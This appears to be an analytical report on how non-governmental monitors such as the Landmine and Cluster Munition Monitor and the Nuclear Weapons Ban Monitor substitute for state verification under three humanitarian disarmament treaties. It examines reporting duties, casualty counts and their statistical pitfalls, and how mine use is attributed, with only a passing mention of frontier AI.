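# Civil-society monitoring reports in place of state verification: landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and frontier AI

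## What verification means and what the three treaties provide

Three treaties each ban a whole class of weapon because of what it does to people. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also known as the Ottawa Convention, covers antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, or Oslo Convention, covers bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) followed in 2017. None of the three created an inspectorate of its own. Non-governmental groups fill part of the gap with regular public reports: the Landmine Monitor, the Cluster Munition Monitor and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (the Ban Monitor). Their record is also relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No treaty limits how states develop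 these systems, and independent monitoring could begin without one.

Campaigners and diplomats use the term humanitarian disarmament for banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people, rather than to balance the military power of rivals. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) traces the approach to the campaign's own work, which six organisations began in October 1992 after seeing what mines did to the communities they served. The preamble of the Mine Ban Treaty, which the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) reproduces, reflects these priorities. It begins with the hundreds of people killed or maimed by mines every week, and mentions only later that a ban would also build confidence between states.

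This difference of purpose probably helps to explain why the treaties have so little inspection. When two rivals cap their missiles to keep a balance, a hidden stock on one side can upset it, so neither will disarm without proof. A government that gives up mines because they maim farmers benefits from its own restraint even if a neighbour cheats, so it can accept a weaker guarantee. That reasoning holds only while the threat from the neighbour seems tolerable. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). All five border Russia, which never joined and uses mines.

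### Who owes what

A state party has ratified or acceded to a treaty and is bound by it. A signatory has signed but not ratified. Under the general law of treaties, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the treaty's specific duties. A non-party has not signed, ratified or acceded.

Human Rights Watch counted 162 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty in November 2026, which leaves 35 of the world's 197 states outside, including China, India, Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists 112 parties and 12 signatories to the Convention on Cluster Munitions as of September. One state has withdrawn, according to the convention's *Basic Background Information* (2026). The TPNW had 75 parties and 26 signatories in December, none of which has nuclear weapons.

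A party cannot move between these categories at will. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the Mine Ban Treaty while it fights Russia. Human Rights Watch considers suspension unlawful under the treaty and Ukraine still bound by all of it. The distinction matters because producing mines, for example, breaches the treaty if Ukraine does it but not if Russia, which is not a party, does.

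### Five jobs

Verification means checking whether states keep an obligation, by a procedure they have accepted and usually with access to sites or records. Monitoring is looser and means systematically collecting and publishing information about conduct, whether or not those being monitored consent. Full verification consists of five tasks, which different bodies can carry out, and a treaty may provide for only some of them.

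Suppose a mine near a border takes off a farmer's foot. Somebody has to collect information by recording the accident, photographing the fragments, and gathering official figures and witness accounts. Checking with access means entering the field and the nearby barracks with a right to be there, questioning soldiers, and comparing the army's stock records with what is in the depot. Attributing the act means establishing which army or armed group laid the mine, and when. Judging the act against the law is a separate step from establishing the facts. For example, a state that laid the mine before joining the treaty has to clear the ground, but it did not breach the treaty by laying the mine. Finally, other states have to respond to a breach, with a question, a deadline, public censure or something stronger.

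A monitor can collect information without anyone's consent, but access requires a state's agreement, given in advance by treaty or on the spot. The three treaties provide very unevenly for the different tasks of verification.

| Job | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | TPNW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Yearly report by each party (Article 7) | Yearly report by each party (Article 7) | One declaration on joining (Article 2); progress reports from parties with weapons to destroy or remove (Article 4) |
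| Checking with access | Fact-finding mission, by vote or by invitation (Article 8) | No standing procedure; the parties may create one | International safeguards on nuclear material (Article 3); an authority to verify elimination (Article 4) |
| Attributing an act | No separate procedure; a mission may gather the facts | None | None |
| Judging against the law | Meeting of the parties | Meeting of the parties | No compliance procedure; the meeting may help to settle disputes |
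| Responding to a breach | The meeting may request measures by a set date | The meeting may suggest ways to resolve the matter | Negotiation, good offices, a recommended time limit |

### Yearly reports under the mine and cluster munition treaties

Under Article 7 of the Mine Ban Treaty, each party must send the UN Secretary-General a transparency report within 180 days of the treaty entering into force for it, and an update by 30 April every year. The report covers the state's laws to carry out the treaty, its stockpile by type and quantity, the location of mined areas as far as the state knows it, the mines it keeps for training, its progress in destroying stocks and converting factories, and its measures to warn the population. Much of this information relates to the treaty's deadlines of four years to destroy stockpiles and ten to clear mined land. The Secretary-General passes the reports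 on to the other parties. Article 7 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions sets the same reporting deadlines and also requires information on help for victims and the money a state spends on carrying out the treaty, among other items.

Some governments have given themselves legal power to collect the information they must report. Australia's act on antipersonnel mines, for example, lets the minister require any person to hand over information relevant to the country's reporting duties (Australian Government, 1998).

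A draft action plan for 2027 to 2031 (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) describes Article 7 reports as "the primary means for monitoring implementation". But the reports are states' own declarations, and Article 7 gives outsiders no means of testing them. Neither treaty provides for anyone to audit a stockpile figure, and neither list of reporting items covers whether the state has used the weapon. A truthful report on mined areas would show newly laid mines, since it should give the date of laying where possible, but a government that has broken the ban has every reason to leave them out.

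### Article 8: questions first, then a visit

Under Article 8 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a party that doubts another's compliance can start by sending it a Request for Clarification through the UN Secretary-General, together with the information behind the doubt. The other state has 28 days to reply. If it does not reply, or the requesting state finds the reply unsatisfactory, the requesting state can take the matter to the next meeting of the parties. It can also propose a special meeting, which takes place if at least a third of the parties agree.

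The meeting first decides whether to pursue the matter, by majority vote if it cannot reach consensus. If it needs more facts, it authorises a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. The Secretary-General appoints them from a list of names supplied by the parties, and may not choose nationals of the states that requested the mission or are directly affected by it. The experts arrive on at least 72 hours' notice and may stay in the country for up to 14 days, with no more than seven days at any one site. The host must give them access to all areas and installations under its control where they might find relevant facts. It may restrict access to protect sensitive equipment or to respect its own constitution on searches and property, but must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. A state under suspicion can also invite a mission without a vote.

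These powers are serious on paper, and some states have prepared for them at home. According to the Australian Government, its act requires the minister to appoint each member of an authorised mission as an inspector, who may enter premises to find out whether Australia has complied. VERTIC (2002), a London research group specialising in verification, wrote a guide to such missions that covers even the facilitation meetings and the final briefing.

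The procedure has two limits. It responds only to a particular accusation and includes no routine visits, so it misses violations that nobody suspects. And only a government that is a party can start it, so a campaign group with photographs of fresh mines cannot. The government must accuse a named state in writing, which may strain relations between them. Once a mission has reported, the meeting can ask the state, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, to put things right within a set period, or it can suggest other procedures under international law. It cannot impose sanctions itself. Criminal punishment of individuals is left to national laws, which the parties must adopt.

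The Convention on Cluster Munitions includes only the first steps of this procedure: a request for clarification, 28 days to reply, and referral to a meeting of the parties. Its Article 8 does not provide for fact-finding missions. The meeting may suggest ways to clarify or settle the matter and may adopt other procedures, so a right of access would require a later decision. Review conferences have agreed action plans for both treaties. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Oslo Action Plan* (2019) has a chapter on measures to ensure compliance, but such plans are political commitments and add no legal power to enter a site.

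### The nuclear treaty: declarations, safeguards and an unfilled post

The TPNW provides for inspectors but relies on other bodies to supply them. The treaty text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), first requires each party to send the UN Secretary-General a declaration within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for that party. The declaration must state whether the party ever had nuclear weapons and eliminated them before joining, whether it has any now, and whether another state keeps any on its territory. The Secretary-General sends the declarations to the other parties, as the *Treaty overview* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also describes. Unlike an Article 7 report, the declaration requires no yearly update.

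The TPNW also requires safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material in peaceful use does not go into weapons. Under Article 3, a party that has never had nuclear weapons must keep whatever safeguards obligations it had when the treaty entered into force. If it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind that covers all of a state's nuclear material, it must start negotiating one with the IAEA within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. Article 4 sets a stricter standard for states that gave up nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 or that join while they still have them. Their agreements must give credible assurance that declared material stays in peaceful use and that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

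The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires the most assurance from states that have given up nuclear weapons. It mainly requires other parties not to weaken the safeguards they already have. If one of these parties has an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, it must keep it, but those without one need not sign it. Safeguards track nuclear material, so they do little to verify the bans on threatening to use nuclear weapons, helping another state with its arsenal or hosting an ally's bombs.

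Article 4 gives a state two ways to eliminate its weapons. It may destroy them before joining, in which case it must cooperate with a "competent international authority" that verifies the result. Or it may join with its weapons, take them off operational status at once, and submit a plan for their destruction within 60 days, which it then negotiates with the authority and the parties approve. A state that hosts another's weapons need only ensure their prompt removal and then submit a declaration that it has done so. Article 4 gives the authority no express role in confirming the removal.

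The parties have to designate this authority, and they appear not to have done so. In March 2025 an informal working group under Malaysia and New Zealand, whose report is in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Third Meeting of States Parties*, was still considering Article 4. At the first review conference, which closed on 4 December 2026, states were still stressing the need to advance a mechanism for verifying disarmament, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The Associated Press account of the outcome, published by WPXI as *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, mentions a UN-managed programme for people harmed by nuclear tests but not the designation of an authority.

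The vacancy has no practical effect yet, because no nuclear-armed state has joined. Under Article 4, the Secretary-General must call an extraordinary meeting if one joins before the role is filled. There is no agreement yet on who should fill it. VCDNP's *Vienna Launch of the 2019 Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* (2020) summarises a discussion in which one participant wanted the IAEA to handle only unclassified forms of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and a new body to verify the dismantling of arsenals.

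If one party to the TPNW believes that another is breaking the treaty, Article 11 provides for consultation and negotiation. The meeting of the parties may offer its good offices and recommend a time limit. The article has no equivalent of the 28-day request or the fact-finding mission.

### States outside the treaties

The three treaties impose none of these duties on non-parties. A non-party does not have to file an Article 7 report or TPNW declaration, or answer a Request for Clarification from a party. Non-parties may have duties under other agreements, and many non-parties to the TPNW already accept IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

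Much of the conduct at issue takes place in states outside the treaties. Human Rights Watch names Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as recent users of antipersonnel mines, and all but Ukraine are non-parties to the Mine Ban Treaty. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that 43 states engaged in activities in 2025 that conflicted with the TPNW's prohibitions, none of them party to the treaty. Non-parties are invited to attend TPNW meetings as observers. WPXI reported that 46 countries attended the 2026 review conference as observers, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states did.

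### Where the reports came from

According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (the Monitor), the research programme that produces the two weapons reports, governments came to rely on the International Campaign to Ban Landmines for data while negotiating the Mine Ban Treaty. The campaign created the Landmine Monitor in June 1998 and published its first report in May 1999, in time for the first meeting of the treaty's parties. In November 2008, weeks before the Convention on Cluster Munitions opened for signature, the programme decided to cover that treaty too. It published its first report on cluster munitions in May 2009 and began the separate annual *Cluster Munition Monitor* in 2010.

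Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that also clears mines, set up the Ban Monitor in 2018, according to VCDNP. The TPNW entered into force more than two years later, so the researchers were at first assessing states against a treaty that did not yet bind anyone. They still cover all 197 states, but reflect the legal difference between them by assessing whether parties and signatories are "compliant" and whether non-parties are "compatible" with the treaty.

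The International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls the Monitor the de facto monitoring regime for both treaties and an example of "civil society-based verification", but the same preface also states that the Monitor is "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". The second description is more accurate. The Monitor's researchers mainly collect and analyse publicly available information. They make occasional field missions but do not report from war zones, and they have no treaty right to enter a depot or a minefield. They can attribute responsibility and judge compliance where public evidence allows, but only governments can respond formally. The researchers also cannot send a state a question that it must answer within 28 days, so the preface invites governments to send in comments, clarifications and corrections.

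## How the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor compiles its reports and counts casualties

Each edition of the *Landmine Monitor* covers the previous calendar year. The 2025 edition, published in December 2025, covers 2024 and later events up to October 2025 where the editors could include them. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, twelve editors worked on it in three teams from January to October. Five covered ban policy (use, production, trade and stockpiles), six covered impact (contaminated land, clearance, casualties and help for survivors), and one tracked government spending on mine action, which is work that reduces the harm mines do. More than a dozen researchers supplied material on more than 30 countries, with help from campaigners. A consultant and a few staff members did the final editing in October and November.

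Much of the Monitor's material comes from governments' Article 7 reports, their requests for more time to clear land, and their statements at treaty meetings. The editors also send out a questionnaire, and the footnotes record who replied and when. Peru's mine action centre answered on 13 March 2025 and Serbia's on 27 March, while staff of MAG, a charity that clears mines, were still answering in August. Some exchanges last for months, such as one with an official at Sudan's mine action centre, who replied in March and wrote again in September.

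Officials in some states outside the treaty also answer. In 2025, for example, Azerbaijan and Libya described how they warn the public about mines. Such a reply takes little effort and makes a government look responsible, so a question about its own use of mines would be a harder test of its willingness to cooperate.

The questionnaire fills some gaps in the official reports, such as figures on risk education (teaching people how to avoid mines) that were missing from the Article 7 reports for Chad and South Sudan. The need for the questionnaire is probably greater under the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Only about half of the parties to that convention regularly file their yearly updates, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's cluster munition report.

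Sometimes the sources disagree. Somalia's Article 7 report put the land released in 2024 at 67.18 square kilometres, while the questionnaire reply from a UN Mine Action Service officer put it at 62.99. The editors used the Article 7 figure because that report recorded four antipersonnel mines destroyed and the reply recorded only one. For the land still to be cleared, one source gave 122.9 square kilometres and the other about 5.4. The editors printed both figures in a footnote and described Somalia's progress towards its 2027 deadline as uncertain.

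A Monitoring and Research Committee reviews the text before publication. The cluster munition report appears in September and the landmine report in November or December, usually shortly before the parties to each treaty meet. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, hosts the launches, which may be why UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* calls the Monitor's staff "UN-backed researchers". At the December 2025 launch, recorded in the UN Office at Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), UNIDIR's speaker called the Monitor a civil society initiative that the institute has long worked with.

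### Fewer researchers, and who pays them

The editorial team has stayed about the same size for a decade, but the network of country researchers seems to have shrunk. In November 2016, Handicap International's *Why is there a need for a Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor?* described about a dozen editors and about forty researchers worldwide. The organisation, which helped to found the Monitor, is now called Humanity & Inclusion. An undated page by Mines Action Canada, a member of the campaign, puts the number of researchers at over 70. The page mentions changes made in 2010, so it is no older than that, but it could be from before or after the 2016 figure.

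Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *The people* names 20 researchers for 2022, in a list not presented as complete. They covered 30 countries, and one person covered 12 of these, all in the Middle East and North Africa. The list includes nobody for Russia, Ukraine or Syria. By 2025 the number of researchers was "more than a dozen". Earlier counts may have included campaigners, whom the 2025 edition thanks separately, but the fall from 40 or more to fewer than 20 is too large for differences in definition alone to explain.

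The loss matters because, according to the Monitor, these researchers gather information that in many cases nobody could gather remotely. They come from the campaign's member groups, journalism and universities. In a country without a researcher, the editors have to rely on officials, charities working there, the press and databases of violent incidents.

Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, the Holy See and private donors funded the Monitor's work in 2025. All the state donors except the United States are parties to the Mine Ban Treaty. The US grant was restricted to research on contamination, casualties, clearance, risk education, victim assistance and mine action funding. It did not cover research on ban policy, which assesses the conduct of governments, including that of the United States. The edition names the donors but does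 not give the sums, so readers cannot tell how much the Monitor depends on any one of them.

Donor funding does not seem to have stopped the Monitor from reporting unfavorable facts about its donors. The 2026 cluster munition report names Germany as the party that keeps the most cluster munitions for training and research, with 50 munitions containing 3,150 submunitions, the small explosives inside them. It also records that in December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution in support of the convention. These facts are public, however, and easy to print. Donor pressure would be more likely to affect which subjects the Monitor can afford to study, as the American restriction did.

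### A campaign that assesses its own treaty

A sceptical government can object that the Monitor is not neutral. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines fought for the ban, publishes the landmine report and uses it to lobby. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the sister campaign against cluster munitions, contributed to the 2026 cluster munition report and cited its findings in a call for "united action" on the day it was released. In 2016 Anne Héry, then Handicap International's director of advocacy, said of the Monitor, "It helps us apply political pressure."

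This could bias the reports in two ways. A campaign may go easy on the parties to its treaty so that the treaty looks successful, and it may want to make the harm look large to attract attention and money. Two organisations on the review committee, Humanity & Inclusion and the Danish aid agency DanChurchAid, have a more direct interest because they run mine action programmes that depend on donors.

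The Monitor relies on its published sources, its review committee and its openness to correction to defend its findings. The sources are the strongest of these, because thousands of readers in government could look up an Article 7 report or follow links in the footnotes to a statement or an extension request. But the footnotes identify questionnaire replies and emails only by name, office and date, so outsiders have to trust the editors' reading of them.

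The committee is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests, because it is a standing committee of the campaign's own governance board. In 2025 its members came from five organisations: the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines, DanChurchAid, Human Rights Watch, Humanity & Inclusion and Mines Action Canada. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) lists the same five. The leaders of the three editorial teams and senior campaign staff also took part, and the campaign's director was a member because of her post. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch sat on the committee and worked on the ban policy team. The reviewers know the subject well, but they belong to the campaign, and some of them wrote parts of the work they review.

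Their review also misses some errors. The 2025 edition lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Peru and Tajikistan among the states whose Article 7 reports broke down risk education figures by age and gender. According to a footnote on the previous page, however, these three supplied their figures only through the questionnaire. The error is minor, but an outside referee asked to check the tables against each other might have caught it.

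The editors sometimes correct the Monitor's country lists. In 2026 they added Ukraine to the list of countries that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, after reviewing evidence of a 2019 missile test. They also removed Angola and Georgia from the list of countries with significant cluster munition contamination. The Monitor's clearance data can be checked against a second report, *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026*, which came out in the same week as the cluster munition report. MAG (2026), which summarises both reports, puts the number of contaminated countries at 27 or more. The Monitor's figure is 29, which includes areas that are not states.

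The findings do not always suit the campaign either. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), the 2026 landmine report concluded that Ukraine, despite having been invaded, was using and producing antipersonnel mines in breach of its obligations. A campaign mainly concerned with protecting the treaty's reputation might have hedged. Few other organisations cover every country, so readers have little to compare such judgements with. Casualty counts are easier to check because several other bodies count the same victims.

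### What counts as a casualty

The Monitor counts people killed or injured by devices that go off when a person or vehicle touches them, comes near them or is present. These are factory-made antipersonnel mines, antivehicle mines, improvised mines and explosive remnants of war, meaning shells, bombs and other munitions that failed to explode or that fighters abandoned. The count includes soldiers, members of armed groups and mine clearers as well as civilians. The Monitor leaves out the families of the dead and injured because it has no substantial data on them.

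The Monitor recorded 6,279 casualties in 2024, of whom 1,945 died, 4,325 survived with injuries and nine had an unknown outcome. The largest group, 2,077 people, were casualties of improvised mines. The Monitor includes any improvised bomb set off by its victim in this category, because investigators usually cannot establish whether a person's weight would have been enough to trigger the device or only a vehicle's, and the editors believe a person would have triggered most of them. This choice doesn't change the total, which also includes casualties of vehicle mines, but it affects how many casualties readers will attribute to the kind of weapon the treaty bans.

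Adding the casualty totals from the landmine and cluster munition reports would count some victims twice. Someone injured by a cluster bomb as it lands appears only in the *Cluster Munition Monitor*, but someone who steps on one of its unexploded submunitions a month later appears in both reports. For 2024, the cluster munition report gave 57 casualties from such remnants and the landmine report gave 58, because the researchers recorded one more between September and December.

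Percentages can mislead even when the count is sound, because the records often lack details such as whether a casualty was a civilian. Civilians made up 86 per cent of all casualties in 2024, but 90 per cent of those whose status the Monitor knew. According to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026), the 84 per cent reported for 2025 refers to people of known status, so it should be compared with the 90 per cent for 2024.

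Le Poidevin (2026), in *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by Ukraine*, reported for Reuters that around two-fifths of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties in 2025 were children, which would be more than 400. Handicap International wrote in its summary that the Monitor recorded at least 34 child casualties and that data on age was extremely limited. The two-fifths figure presumably covers only casualties whose age was recorded, which would be about 85 people.

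### Merging the records

A newspaper might report that a mine injured three people near a village, while a hospital in the same district reports two amputations on the same day. The compiler has to decide whether the two amputees are among the three injured, which makes three victims, or are separate, which makes five. A wrong decision either counts two people twice or leaves them out. Dates, places, names and the type of device help with this decision, but reports from a war often lack most of these.

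The casualty chapter of the 2025 edition explains what the researchers did in particular countries but gives no general rule for matching records. For Ukraine and Yemen, they built their own lists, mainly from press reports and their analysis of the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project (ACLED), a database of violent incidents. Where they have no list of their own, they seem to use one compiler's figures instead of adding several together. This avoids double counting but leaves out anyone recorded only by the other compilers.

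The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025*, published in June 2026, gave 296 casualties in Nigeria, a figure taken from ACLED. Nigeria's Article 7 report gave 577, which matches a UN database for the north-east of the country. In that database, about a third of the incidents behind the 577 casualties were air strikes and artillery fire, which fall outside the Monitor's definition. If those incidents also caused a third of the casualties, about 385 would remain, some 90 more than the Monitor's figure. The remainder may be lower, because air strikes often hurt more people at once than mines do. The Monitor calls 296 a conservative minimum.

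Other compilers' figures, including those in UNICEF's *Myanmar Landmine and Explosive Ordnance Incidents Information*, give an idea of how much the choice of source can affect casualty counts.

| Country and year | The Monitor | Another compiler | Likely reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2024 | 293 | 283 (UN human rights office) | Small difference; the lists may share many sources |
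| Yemen, 2024 | 265 | 260 (Civilian Impact Monitoring Project) | The second figure covers civilians only |
| Myanmar, 2024 | 2,029 | 1,082 (UNICEF) | UNICEF counts civilians only and has fewer records |
| Nigeria, 2025 | 296 (June figure) | 577 (Nigerian government) | The government's source includes air strikes and artillery |

The Monitor's figure for Nigeria is half the government's own, which would be unlikely if the campaign were trying to inflate the toll. Myanmar is the only country in the table where the Monitor's count is far higher than the alternative. It also has the most casualties of any country, so the difference deserves a closer look.

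### Myanmar: 745 in June, 1,891 in November

The June 2026 data listed 745 casualties for Myanmar in 2025. The landmine report published on 24 November listed 1,891, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The figures for Syria, Afghanistan and Ukraine had not changed.

The difference comes from a change of source. The Monitor compiles its Myanmar list once a year from many sources, and the list was not ready in June, so the editors used UNICEF's figure in the meantime and said so in a note. UNICEF counts only civilians, and its totals for Myanmar are well below the Monitor's. For 2024, UNICEF counted 1,082 casualties and the Monitor counted 2,029.

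Leaving out soldiers and fighters cannot explain all of that gap. Worldwide in 2024, the Monitor recorded 593 military casualties, 31 mine clearers and 270 people of unknown status, 894 in all. Even if all of them had been in Myanmar, the Monitor's count there would still include 1,135 civilians, more than UNICEF's total. The real difference in civilian casualties was probably much larger. BNI's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties* gives the civilian share as 86 per cent. That is also the global share, so BNI may have borrowed it, but if it is roughly right for Myanmar, the Monitor recorded about 660 more civilian casualties than UNICEF. In that case, the Monitor's extra sources explain more of the gap than its wider definition does.

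In June a reader could have concluded that casualties in Myanmar had fallen by almost two-thirds in a year and that Syria was now the worst-affected country. The Monitor labelled the figures preliminary and explained the Myanmar number, but people repeat a ranked table more often than its footnote. Leaving Myanmar's entry blank until November would have been safer.

In the Monitor's final figures, worldwide casualties rose by 650 in a year, from 6,279 to 6,929. Syria's total rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602, as people returned to mined land after the fall of the Assad government in December 2024. Myanmar still had the most casualties of any country, but its total fell by about 7 per cent, from 2,029 to 1,891, so it did not contribute to the increase. Most of the coverage missed this decline. The Los Angeles Times reported that landmine deaths in Myanmar had reached a record for the third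 year, and The National attributed the global rise partly to newly laid mines there.

The 2025 casualty count was a five-year high, meaning the highest since 2020. The count was 7,093 in 2020, 5,544 in 2021, 4,709 in 2022, 5,757 in 2023 and 6,279 in 2024. The National incorrectly reported that 2025 was worse than each of the previous five years, although the 2020 count was higher.

### Cluster munitions: from 314 to 1,063

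The Monitor recorded 314 casualties from cluster munitions in 2024 and 1,063 in 2025. MAG described this as an increase of nearly 240 per cent, without mentioning that part of the rise comes from a change in which casualties the researchers could count.

Every recorded casualty in 2024 was a civilian because the researchers left out reports of military casualties, which were too unreliable to use (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025). Humanity & Inclusion's *Cluster Munitions Convention under threat as civilians continue to pay the price* added that many more military casualties had probably gone unreported. The 2025 figure does include people who were not civilians, with civilians making up 87 per cent of the casualties whose status was documented.

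If the 13 per cent share of non-civilians in the documented cases holds for all 1,063 casualties, roughly 140 of them were not civilians, and the civilian toll rose from 314 to about 925. On this estimate, the change in scope accounts for a little under a fifth of the increase, and civilian casualties still almost tripled. The number of non-civilians may be higher if the researchers did not know the status of many victims, since soldiers could make up a larger share of those victims than of the documented cases.

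Ukraine accounts for 734 of the 749 additional casualties worldwide. Ukrinform's *Ukraine records world's highest number of cluster munition casualties over past year* gives 193 casualties there for 2024. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) gives 927 for 2025, with 902 from attacks and 25 from remnants. Either better recording of attacks in Ukraine or a real increase in attacks would have a large effect on the global total. Neither Handicap International's summary nor the press release by Mines Action Canada (2026) mentions a new source for Ukraine.

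Earlier counts give some reason for caution. At the 2023 launch, in UNOG's *UNIDIR Press Conference on the Cluster Ammunitions Monitor* (2023), the campaign reported that 2022 had the highest toll since the reports began, mostly because of the war in Ukraine. Le Poidevin gives that toll as 1,172. The count then fell to 314 within two years and rose above a thousand a year later, though Russia used the weapons throughout. Both the fighting and the chance that somebody records a victim vary that much from year to year. Casualties probably did rise sharply in 2025, since a change of scope explains less than half of the increase, but nobody can yet say with confidence that they more than tripled.

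Even the year's ranking is uncertain. Reuters called the year the third-highest on record, Humanity & Inclusion the second-highest, and Mines Action Canada's press release only "one of the highest".

### The casualties that no list includes

All of these totals are minimums. According to the 2025 landmine report, many casualties go unrecorded every year, especially in countries at war that have no working system for reporting injuries. Conflict databases may also miss the injured, because many measure harm by deaths. This is a serious limitation because these weapons injure more people than they kill. In the June 2026 data, 70 per cent of casualties whose outcome was known survived.

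The Monitor warns that close agreement between its casualty figures and those of other organizations does not mean the figures are complete. Its total for Ukraine in 2024 differed from the UN human rights office's by only ten, and its total for Yemen differed from the Civilian Impact Monitoring Project's by five, but the editors concluded that all the compilers had undercounted because they relied on the same limited reporting.

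A statistical method called capture-recapture shows why matching totals prove so little. Suppose one compiler has a list of *n₁* victims, a second has *n₂*, and *m* people appear on both. The second compiler then found a share *m/n₁* of the first one's victims. If the two worked independently, the second compiler probably found about the same share of all victims, so the true total *N* is roughly

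*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

If the two lists for Ukraine, with 293 and 283 people, cover the same kinds of victim, the formula's estimate depends on how many people appear on both. If all 283 people on the shorter list are also on the longer one, the estimate is 293 and the lists are close to complete. With only 140 people on both, it rises to about 590, which would mean each list has missed about half of the victims. The published totals would be the same in either case, so the compilers would have to compare their lists person by person or incident by incident to find the overlap.

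The method's main weakness is that it assumes the sources are independent. Two compilers who read the same newspapers will tend to find and miss the same victims, so their lists will overlap heavily and the formula will give too low an estimate. The method works better with sources that learn about victims in different ways, such as hospital records and police reports.

Household surveys avoid this problem. Interviewers visit a random sample of homes, ask whether a mine or bomb has killed or injured anyone in the family, and scale up the answers to the whole population. They can find a farmer who died before reaching a hospital and never appeared in a newspaper. But interviewers need safe access to the area and a reasonable idea of how many people live there. Both are hard to get during a war, when the figures matter most for the yearly reports. The sample also misses families who have fled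 or died out.

Such corrections arrive late. Loren Persi Vicentic, whom UNIDIR's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026 global launch* (2026) lists as the report's research lead, told journalists in 2025 that the true toll of cluster munitions in Ukraine was probably much higher than the recorded one, and that an accurate number could be years away. He pointed to Syria and Yemen, where the scale of the casualties became clear only years later. In Laos, which American aircraft bombed in the 1960s and 1970s, he said it took decades before surveys confirmed estimates that cluster munition strikes had killed or injured many thousands of people.

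## How the use of mines and cluster munitions is established and attributed

A researcher can count a casualty knowing only that a mine or shell exploded, but to find that a government used the weapon, the researcher must also show what the device was, when it arrived and which force put it there. The Monitor does not report from war zones, so most of its findings on use rest on evidence from others, including deminers, journalists, human rights investigators and, increasingly, soldiers who film their own work.

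### The chain of evidence

The city of Izium in eastern Ukraine is a useful example because most of the evidence is public. Russian forces controlled it from the start of April until 10 September 2022. Nine days later, Human Rights Watch began three weeks of research in the district, interviewing more than 100 people, including mine victims, doctors and deminers. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, all of them had seen mines on the ground, knew someone injured by one, or had been warned about them during the occupation. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that rockets had scattered antipersonnel mines in and around the city, near Russian military facilities, causing at least 11 civilian casualties.

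A case usually begins with a physical object or a photograph of one, from which investigators identify the type of weapon. In May 2023, a person clearing land in the Kharkiv region posted photographs of spent rocket sections. Their index numbers matched the Uragan 9M27K3, a 220-millimetre rocket that carries 312 PFM-1S mines, which are small plastic mines that explode under pressure. Because the rocket carries no other payload, its remains are evidence of mine-laying even if nobody has photographed a mine.

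Soldiers can set several Soviet-designed mines, such as the OZM-72 and the MON series, to explode either on an operator's command or when a person pulls a tripwire. The Mine Ban Treaty bans only the tripwire setup, so a picture of the mine's body is weak evidence of banned use unless it also shows the fuze or the wire.

Researchers then need a place and a date. They can often find the place by geolocation, matching landmarks in a picture to maps or satellite images. The date is harder to establish. Factory markings give only the earliest possible date, which for the Izium rockets was 1986, when a Soviet factory made them. Where there are no markings, the editors may reason that a mine was probably laid recently if it injured a farmer on a path that villagers had used safely until shortly before. They argue this way about Myanmar and, more cautiously, about Iran. The argument can mislead,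 since people may walk past an old mine for years.

Knowing who controlled the ground helps narrow down who used the mines. The army that holds a field is the most likely to have laid any mines placed there by hand, while mines that arrive by rocket probably come from its enemy. This pointed to Ukraine at Izium, because Russia had little reason to fire mines at its own positions. Drones have made this inference less reliable, since both armies in Ukraine now use them to drop mines on ground they do not hold.

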